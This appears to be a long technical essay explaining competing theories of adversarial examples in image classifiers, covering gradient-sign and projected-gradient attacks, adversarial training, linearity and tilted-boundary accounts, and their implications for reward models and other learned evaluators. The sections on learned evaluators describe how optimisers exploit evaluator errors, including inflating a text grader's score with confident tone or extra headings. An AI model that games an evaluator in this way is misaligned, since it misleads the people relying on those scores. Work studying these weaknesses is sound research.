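# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: the competing explanations and what each implies for learned evaluators

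## What adversarial examples are and what it would mean to have none

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained neural network gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "panda". The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the problem in its present form since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. Developers now use trained networks to grade the work of other AI systems, and a grader with the same weakness would give high marks to bad work.

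In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

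### A definition

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image that it labels correctly and $y$ for the true label. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y,$$

while the true label of $x + \delta$ is still $y$. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list the usual norms. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. A budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ lets every colour value in the picture move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

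The perturbation budget must be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that changing each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and a classifier is not at fault for failing on that. Smaller perturbations may also make the true label unclear. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations optimised against many networks at once sometimes look meaningful to people, which hints that they may change people's answers too.

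### Attacks and defences

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. For each number one could adjust, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training uses the gradient over the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to shift them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient over the pixels to shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

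Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so each pixel moves by the whole budget. Iterated attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and move the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The standard version is projected gradient descent.

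Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it at a budget of 8/255. It got 87.3% of unaltered images right, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower, so testers want attacks at least as strong as the ones used in training. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the training attack took three steps and one of the test attacks took a hundred.

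The CIFAR-10 network had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to raise the network's current loss. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part finds parameters that keep the average loss low under those changes. If that loss were nearly zero, almost no attack within the budget would work.

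An image with $n$ colour values is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier switches from one label to another. In a two-dimensional example, a straight line on a page perfectly separates dots of two colours, and a small square around each dot represents the budget. Some squares cross the line, and the points inside them that lie on the wrong side are adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend much more.

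The other term, the data manifold, refers to the surfaces where the inputs of interest are assumed to lie. Almost every point in the space of images is meaningless static. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that machine learning researchers commonly assume these surfaces have far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Moving along the surface for the digit 7 gives tilted or shifted 7s, while moving off it gives images unlike anything in the training data.

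### The 2013 discovery and the "pockets" guess

Attacks on trained classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". Serban and colleagues trace the first publication to 2004, when researchers got junk mail past spam filters by editing the messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed how small a change could be enough. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest $r$, in Euclidean norm, with $f(x+r) = l$ and all pixel values still in the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a gradient-based optimiser. This worked on every sample they tried, on classifiers of handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network of about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. One figure shows unrelated photographs, each with a nearly identical altered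 copy that AlexNet labels "ostrich".

This seemed paradoxical, because the same networks did well on test images that were not in their training data. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test image, as rational numbers lie among the reals. They described these inputs as occupying low-probability "pockets" and said they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur.

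*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the analogy concrete with a toy classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. The classifier gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so measured accuracy is perfect, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

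Taken literally, the pocket explanation also cannot hold for a network whose scores vary continuously with the input. If one label scores clearly higher than the others at some input, all inputs close enough to it get the same label. Pockets could still be small and numerous, but Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against that. When they moved images steadily along the gradient-sign direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. They also asked why separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

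A calculation in the 2013 paper has held up better. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, roughly 790,000, is a bound for the whole network. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

### What an explanation has to account for

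Nearly every input is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack that changed each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to a quarter of the pixel range, which left the digits easy for people to read. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, so adversarial examples don't require a deep network.

The changes are also tiny and don't look like anything recognisable. On AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pattern added to the panda looks like coloured static and doesn't resemble a gibbon.

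Random noise, by contrast, does very little. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got half of them right. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise image by image. They trained 45 networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and found the size of a successful attack on each vulnerable image. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same size, and of two, five and ten times that size. Even at the largest size, most failed to change the classification. Training on noisy images gave little protection against attacks and lowered accuracy considerably.

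Perturbations often transfer from the network they were made for to another. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the digit training set in two. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. The table gives error rates on altered test digits.

| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
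|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that make A fail transfer only weakly to C. When the changes are about 60% larger, C fails on 43% of the digits, even though it shares no training images with A. The quirks of one training run alone can't easily explain this result.

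Adversarial training only partly helps. It cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network made its remaining mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4%. Protection can also fail just beyond the perturbation budget used in training. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 held up well to that point, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. After a decade of work, accuracy under attack has risen but remains well below accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, so attacks still defeat it on about a fifth of the images it can otherwise label. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%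 on untouched images.

The competing explanations for adversarial examples are linearity, tilted decision boundaries, the lack of training signal off the data manifold, a dimpled boundary that stays close to the data, reliance on texture, non-robust features, and superposition. Each explains some of these facts better than it explains others.

### Learned evaluators

A learned evaluator is a trained network whose output people use as a score of quality. One kind is the reward model, which developers train on human judgements of a chatbot's answers and whose scores they then use to train the chatbot. Game-playing programs use another kind, the value network, to estimate how good a position is. A language model can also act as a judge by grading text against written instructions.

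Developers usually run an optimiser on a learned evaluator's scores, meaning any procedure that searches for inputs with high scores. It may follow the gradient of the score, much as an iterated attack does, draw a thousand candidates and keep the best, or train a second network to produce outputs that score well. Even if nobody intends any harm, the optimiser favours inputs with high scores, including those that score high by mistake.

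Let $e(x)$ be the evaluator's score and $q(x)$ the score under the standard it was meant to learn, such as the considered judgement of the people who supplied the training data. An adversarial input to the evaluator is any $x$ for which $e(x)$ is much higher than $q(x)$. Unlike the definition for classifiers, this one involves no original image and no limit on the size of the change. An attacker of classifiers maximises the loss over small changes to a given picture, whereas an optimiser maximises $e$ over everything it can produce. The classifier papers described so far do not discuss evaluators, so applying their explanations to evaluators is an inference. One reason it could fail is that the optimiser searches a different range of inputs.

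### Three meanings of "no adversarial inputs"

Saying that an evaluator has no adversarial inputs could mean that none exist within a small distance of natural inputs, that none exist anywhere in input space, or that a given search with a given amount of computing power will not find any. Whether better training could produce such an evaluator depends on which of these is meant.

Robust accuracy measures how a model performs under small changes to natural inputs, and a high score is little evidence of how it performs on other inputs. Suppose an evaluator scores cake recipes by $x$, their grams of sugar. Recipes in the training data contain between 10 and 80 grams. True quality is $q(x) = x$ up to 100 grams and falls as $q(x) = 200 - x$ beyond that. The evaluator has learned $e(x) = x$. With a budget of 5 grams, it has no adversarial inputs near any real recipe, because $e$ and $q$ agree up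 to 100 grams. Adversarial training at that budget would therefore correct nothing, and neither would training on a million more ordinary recipes. But an optimiser that follows the slope of $e$ will keep adding sugar. At 1,000 grams, the score is 1,000 and the true quality is −800.

Image classifiers also make errors of this kind on inputs far from their training data. In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the researchers fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the mistakes.

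They then trained a network until it made no errors on such noise, but a single gradient step from a noise image produced errors again. A search that used the gradient could therefore find many adversarial inputs, even though sampling noise at random found none.

A claim about what a search can find therefore has to specify the search. Mądry and colleagues restarted their iterated attack from 100,000 random positions around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured only that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

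If a network had no adversarial inputs anywhere, the other two claims would also hold, but testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible inputs to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which allows more than $10^{7000}$ different pictures. For an evaluator in use, the claim about search is usually the relevant one, and how demanding it is depends on the optimiser. The same reward model might be good enough for picking the best of sixteen answers but fail when a developer trains a chatbot against it for weeks.

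## Linearity in high-dimensional inputs

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear function of many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

### The argument for a linear classifier

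Take a classifier that multiplies each of an image's $n$ colour values by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. An attacker may change every value by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative, so the perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every value now pushes the score the same way, and the score rises by

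$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on the number of values, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to it.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.007, as in the panda example, and $m$ is 0.01. A 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 values, so its score shifts by about 0.055. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so its score shifts by about 10.5. If changing the label takes a shift of 1, the attack fails on the digit and succeeds on the photograph, even though it changes each value by the same amount in both.

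Random noise has little effect on the same sum because, when a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 0.002 for the digit and 0.027 for the photograph. The attack on the photograph shifts the sum 388 times as far as typical noise of the same size. This cancellation also explains why training on noisy images gives little protection. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network this way, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

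### From linear classifiers to networks

Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network is exactly linear in its input. Designers like such units because they are easy to train. Older networks used units with an S-shaped response, and their designers tuned them to stay on the nearly straight middle of the curve.

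If a network is close to linear within the perturbation budget, the gradient of the loss plays the same role as the weights of a linear model. The one-step gradient-sign attack should then work well, because it is the best possible attack on a linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several classifiers, including softmax regression, a maxout network and an RBF network. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, and each maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point, so it is far from linear.

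| Classifier | Images | Budget | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | Digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | Digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

(Preprocessing had changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 images, so the budgets of 0.1 and 0.25 aren't directly comparable.) The RBF network also makes many mistakes, but with almost no confidence.

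Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task may all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from that data, so their gradients would point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When softmax regression also misclassified one of these images, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When an RBF network did, it chose the same label 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, though not all of it. Averaging several networks doesn't help much either, as one would expect if they share a roughly linear component. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

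### Theorems about random networks

The worked example is somewhat unrealistic because it keeps the average weight at 0.01 while the image grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that real weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Developers start training from random weights, scaled so that signals neither explode nor fade as they pass through the layers. A unit with $n$ inputs gets weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. With random Gaussian weights on this scale, $m$ is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, and a budget of 0.007 shifts the score by 0.16 for the digit and 2.2 for the photograph. The photograph is still the easier target, but its shift is 14 times the digit's instead of 192 times.

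Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt{n}$ growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones (which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image). The growth hardly depends on how the layers are arranged. But their theorem is about the slope of the loss at a single point, and a steep slope doesn't help an attacker if the loss levels off before the label changes.

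Other researchers have therefore asked whether a network's gradient stays nearly constant as the input changes. Suppose first that the score is linear, the image's $n$ values have typical size 1, and each weight is drawn at random with variance $1/n$. The image, as a vector, then has length about $\sqrt{n}$, while the score and its gradient both have typical size 1. Moving the image a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that opposes the score's sign, flips that sign. This distance is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the image's length, or 3.6% for the digit and 0.26% for the photograph. A non-linear network has the same weakness if its gradient barely changes over that distance.

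In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) studied fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and a single output whose sign gives the label. They proved that, for any fixed non-zero input, one step along the gradient flips the sign with high probability. The size of the step relative to the input is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension. The proof requires that the number of layers stay fixed as the network grows and that no layer be exponentially wider than another. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because they also showed that random networks can be so deep that their output is almost constant, so an attacker can't flip its sign.

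Image classifiers are usually convolutional, and the equivalent theorem for them is recent. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached essentially the smallest distance possible, again of relative order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for typical inputs. The core of their proof is short. With high probability, three things are true of a random convolutional network at a given image:

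- The output is at most some constant $a$ in size.
- The gradient has length at least some constant $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient is therefore at least $2C/3$ long throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ moves the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. They also showed that a single gradient step is enough, with probability at least 0.95. They assume a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and smooth activation functions. The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU but allows its smooth variants, and they conjecture that the result holds for the ReLU too.

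An earlier theorem does cover convolutional ReLU networks, with almost no limit on width, but it is weaker evidence for the linear account. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) starts from the fact that random weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input doesn't change the statistics of the network's output. In the simplest case, half of all rotated versions of an input get one label and half get the other. In high dimensions, almost every point lies very close to any region that fills half of the space, so an input with the other label must be nearby. The proof doesn't require the network to be nearly linear, and it gives no method for finding the adversarial example.

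All these theorems are about untrained networks. Such a network hasn't learned any correct answers, so the theorems show only that a perturbation can flip the sign of its output. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and whether trained networks have adversarial examples for the same reason.

### Does the ordinary score grow too?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found the original argument unconvincing even for linear classifiers. The attack adds $\epsilon m n$ to the score, but the score $w \cdot x$ is also a sum over $n$ values. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the unperturbed score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the attack gets no stronger relative to it.

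They tested this by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

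They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce them. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, so the input has 10,000 dimensions. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right about equally. Moving a white image to the decision boundary requires turning its right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

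Whether the objection holds depends on how well the images line up with the weights. Measure pixel values from mid-grey, put the decision boundary at a score of zero, and let every weight have size $m$ and every pixel value size $s$. If a pixel has the same sign as its weight, it raises the score by $ms$; otherwise it lowers the score by $ms$. Let $A$ be the share of pixels that agree with their weights minus the share that disagree, and suppose it is positive. The score is then $A m s n$, and an attack cancels it when

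$$\epsilon m n > A m s n, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \epsilon > A s.$$

The number of dimensions cancels. If $A$ stays the same as images get larger, the attack gets no easier, as Tanay and Griffin argue. On the right half of their black-and-white images, $A$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5, so the attacker has to change every pixel by half its range.

If the pixels have no particular relation to the weights, agreements and disagreements nearly cancel. $A$ is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the score grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, and the original argument holds. With $s = 0.25$, the attacker needs to change each pixel by 0.009 for the digit but only 0.0006 for the photograph, about a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The random-network theorems describe this case of unrelated pixels and weights, since random weights have no systematic relation to any input.

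Trained networks could fall anywhere between the two. A trained classifier must line up with its images to some extent or it would not be accurate. But its weights can also contain patterns that ordinary images hardly activate. These add almost nothing to the ordinary score, while an attacker can use them in full. (Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, a tilted decision boundary, starts from such directions.)

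Two experiments suggest that networks do not behave like Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The copies add no information, and accuracy stayed the same, but the average gradient after training grew like $\sqrt{n}$, and vulnerability grew with it. Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged their images artificially, so the different results probably come from the classifiers. A well-regularised linear classifier learns smooth weights that resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. A network starts from random weights, and training may never remove the parts of them that the training images don't affect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found support for this explanation. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images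 but grew on test images, as if the network fell back on its initial behaviour away from the training images.

The other experiment used real detail instead of copied pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks on them, many with defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attacker needs to succeed on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this fell about 6-fold from the smallest to the largest images of food, and more than 20-fold when the task was to identify which AI system generated a picture.

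The squared change should fall 39-fold if $A$ shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and not at all if $A$ stayed constant. For these networks, the drop is somewhere in between. This comparison is rough because the most robust network was not the same one at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not claim to know whether geometry, the images or the design of the networks is responsible.

### How straight trained networks are

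The linear account also assumes that a trained network is roughly linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through input space passes from one piece to the next. The line between an image and its one-step adversarial example crossed many pieces, whereas both would lie on the same piece if the account were literally true. On one of the two datasets, lines in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in random directions.

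Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that crossing many pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

This refutes the strict version. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, because an attacker only needs the score to keep moving in the intended direction overall. Suppose the gradient for a digit image changes by a random vector 2.5 times as long as the gradient itself. The slope in the gradient-sign direction was about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, or 22, times the length of the original gradient, and the random change typically adds or subtracts only 2.5 times that length. The attack therefore becomes about a tenth stronger or weaker. But the real changes may not be random,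 and an average error doesn't measure how much of the change lies in the attack direction.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence that the gradient at the starting image remains informative. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences at many strengths, and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever defence it had.

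Sotoudeh and Thakur made another observation that looks awkward for the claim that networks are "too linear". Networks that had gone through robust training crossed up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were more linear. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned this into a training method. Their starting point is an inequality for the change in the loss $\ell$ under any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

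$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The first term on the right is the change in the loss predicted from the slope at $x$. The second, $\gamma$, is the largest error this straight-line prediction makes anywhere within the budget. If both are small, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues added both to the training loss as penalties.

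On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network trained this way kept 51.1% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 48.8% for the same design after adversarial training. Its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points between the weakest and strongest attacks, while the adversarially trained network's fell by 8. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the method reached 47% at a budget of 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty against "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on one-step attacks, which take little compute, suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones.

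The inequality resolves most of the apparent conflict. A linear function is vulnerable if it is steep and robust if it is nearly flat. Curvature alone does not protect a network, and it can make a vulnerable network look robust. When Qin and colleagues used attacks of only one or two steps for adversarial training, $\gamma$ was around 10; with four or more steps it was around 0.1. The loss surface of the weakly trained networks was so irregular that gradient-based attacks failed on it, although a stronger attack could still find adversarial examples. Ordinary networks are more accurately described as too steep in too many directions at once than as too linear.

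### What the account predicts about better training

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that linearity doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable for neural networks in general. With enough units, a network with a hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including one that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. A purely linear classifier cannot represent such a function. But ordinary training doesn't require a network to resist small changes to its input, so there is no reason to expect that it will.

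More data, more computing power or a larger network of the same kind should therefore not remove the weakness unless the training objective changes. More training can even make it worse. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training on after the training loss had reached its minimum raised test accuracy slightly but severely damaged robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients.

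A better objective could help by making the gradients smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small perturbations, adversarial training is approximately equivalent to penalising the size of the gradient. At first they could strengthen the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point accuracy fell quickly, while many adversarial perturbations were still too small for a person to see.

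The other remedy is to make the network less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the near-linear parts that make networks vulnerable also make them easy to train. They tried several designs with strongly nonlinear units, including deep RBF networks, but every design nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training data. They hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually solve this problem.

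None of these papers discusses learned evaluators, so the rest is inference. The derivation applies most directly to an evaluator that scores images, since an optimiser can slightly change thousands of pixel values at once. It applies less well to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The nearest equivalent would be many minor traits that each raise an answer's score slightly, such as a confident tone or an extra heading. An optimiser that adds all of them together could raise the score a lot without improving the answer.

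On the linear account, smaller gradients could remove the adversarial inputs near natural ones but leave many further away. If an evaluator's score never rises by more than 0.01 per unit of distance, the score can rise by at most 0.05 within 5 units of a natural input, but by up to 10 within 1,000 units. Removing the distant adversarial inputs as well would require a score that levels off or falls on unfamiliar inputs. The RBF network behaves this way, and it made no confident errors on the random-noise images that fooled the maxout network. However, it generalises poorly because it recognises little that is far from its stored points.

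## Decision boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation and proposed that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary runs close to the data. Training puts the boundary between the two classes, but constrains it only in the regions that contain training images. The boundary extends through the rest of input space, and it can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data.

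Suppose each image has only two pixels. The first is negative in one class and positive in the other, and the second is always 0, so every image lies on the horizontal axis of a graph. A vertical line through the origin separates the classes perfectly, and so does a line through the origin only 5 degrees from horizontal. An image whose first pixel is 0.5 is 0.5 away from the vertical line but only 0.044 away from the nearly horizontal one. The smallest change that moves the image across the nearly horizontal line is mostly to the second pixel, which has nothing to do with the class.

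With thousands of pixels instead of two, a random change is very unlikely to point at the boundary. A classifier can therefore withstand noise even when its boundary is close to every image.

### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by comparing a boundary with that of the nearest-centroid classifier. This classifier averages the training images in each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them.

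Call the classes $I$ and $J$ and their average images $i$ and $j$. A linear classifier with a weight vector $c$ of length 1 and an offset $c_0$ puts an image $x$ at a signed distance $d(x) = c \cdot x + c_0$ from its boundary. Moving $x$ straight to the boundary and the same distance beyond it gives the mirror image,

$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c.$$

The classifier gives $x$ and its mirror image $m(x)$ opposite labels with equal confidence. If the mirror image of a handwritten 3 is a real 7, the classifier has made no mistake. This leads to Tanay and Griffin's strict condition that a classifier has no adversarial examples if and only if mirroring swaps classes $I$ and $J$. Mirroring would then also swap the two class averages, so only the nearest-centroid boundary can meet the condition. Usually even that boundary fails, because the mirror image of a 3 is rarely a real 7.

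Since almost every classifier fails the strict condition, a graded measure is more useful. Tanay and Griffin define adversarial strength as

$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|}\right).$$

It is large when the mirror image of one class's average lands close to where it started and far from the other class's average.

If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, this measure reduces to an angle. Let $2R$ be the distance between $i$ and $j$, and let $\delta$ be the angle between $c$ and the line from $i$ to $j$, which Tanay and Griffin call the deviation angle. The points $i$, $m(i)$ and $j$ then form a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of $2R$ and sides of $2R\cos\delta$ and $2R\sin\delta$. The ratio in the formula is $\tan\delta$, so $s = \delta$. The deviation angle is zero for the nearest-centroid classifier. At 81 degrees, the average image is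 16% as far from the boundary as it would be with no tilt.

### Tilting with almost no loss of accuracy

Now pick a direction in which the images barely vary and tilt the boundary along it. Let $u$ be an image's coordinate along the original weight vector, $v$ its coordinate along the low-variance direction, and $\theta$ the tilt. With the boundary at zero, the score is

$$d = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta.$$

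If $v$ is zero for every image, tilting by less than 90 degrees multiplies all scores by the same positive number, so no label changes. If $v$ varies slightly, labels change only for images that were already very close to the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin worked out how many labels change when $u$ and $v$ follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, with variances $V_u$ and $V_v$. Increasing the tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes this share of the labels:

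$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{V_v}{V_u}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{V_v}{V_u}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

In their example, $V_u$ is 1, $V_v$ is one millionth, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees (10% to 90% of a right angle). The square root is 0.001 and the two tangents are 0.158 and 6.31, so the bracket comes to about 0.0062. Dividing by $\pi$ gives 0.002, so 0.2% of labels change. The same tilt brings the typical image about six times closer to the boundary. Tilting to 99% of a right angle would bring it 63 times closer than at the starting tilt and change 2% of labels.

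If the data have directions of low variance, then for nearly any accurate linear classifier there is another that is almost as accurate but far more vulnerable. This doesn't yet explain why training would produce the vulnerable one.

### Overfitting and the three types

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set that don't hold for new data. A few odd training images may fall on the wrong side of a sensible boundary. Tilting the boundary along low-variance directions can correct those errors while hardly affecting the other images. Regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights, should discourage this.

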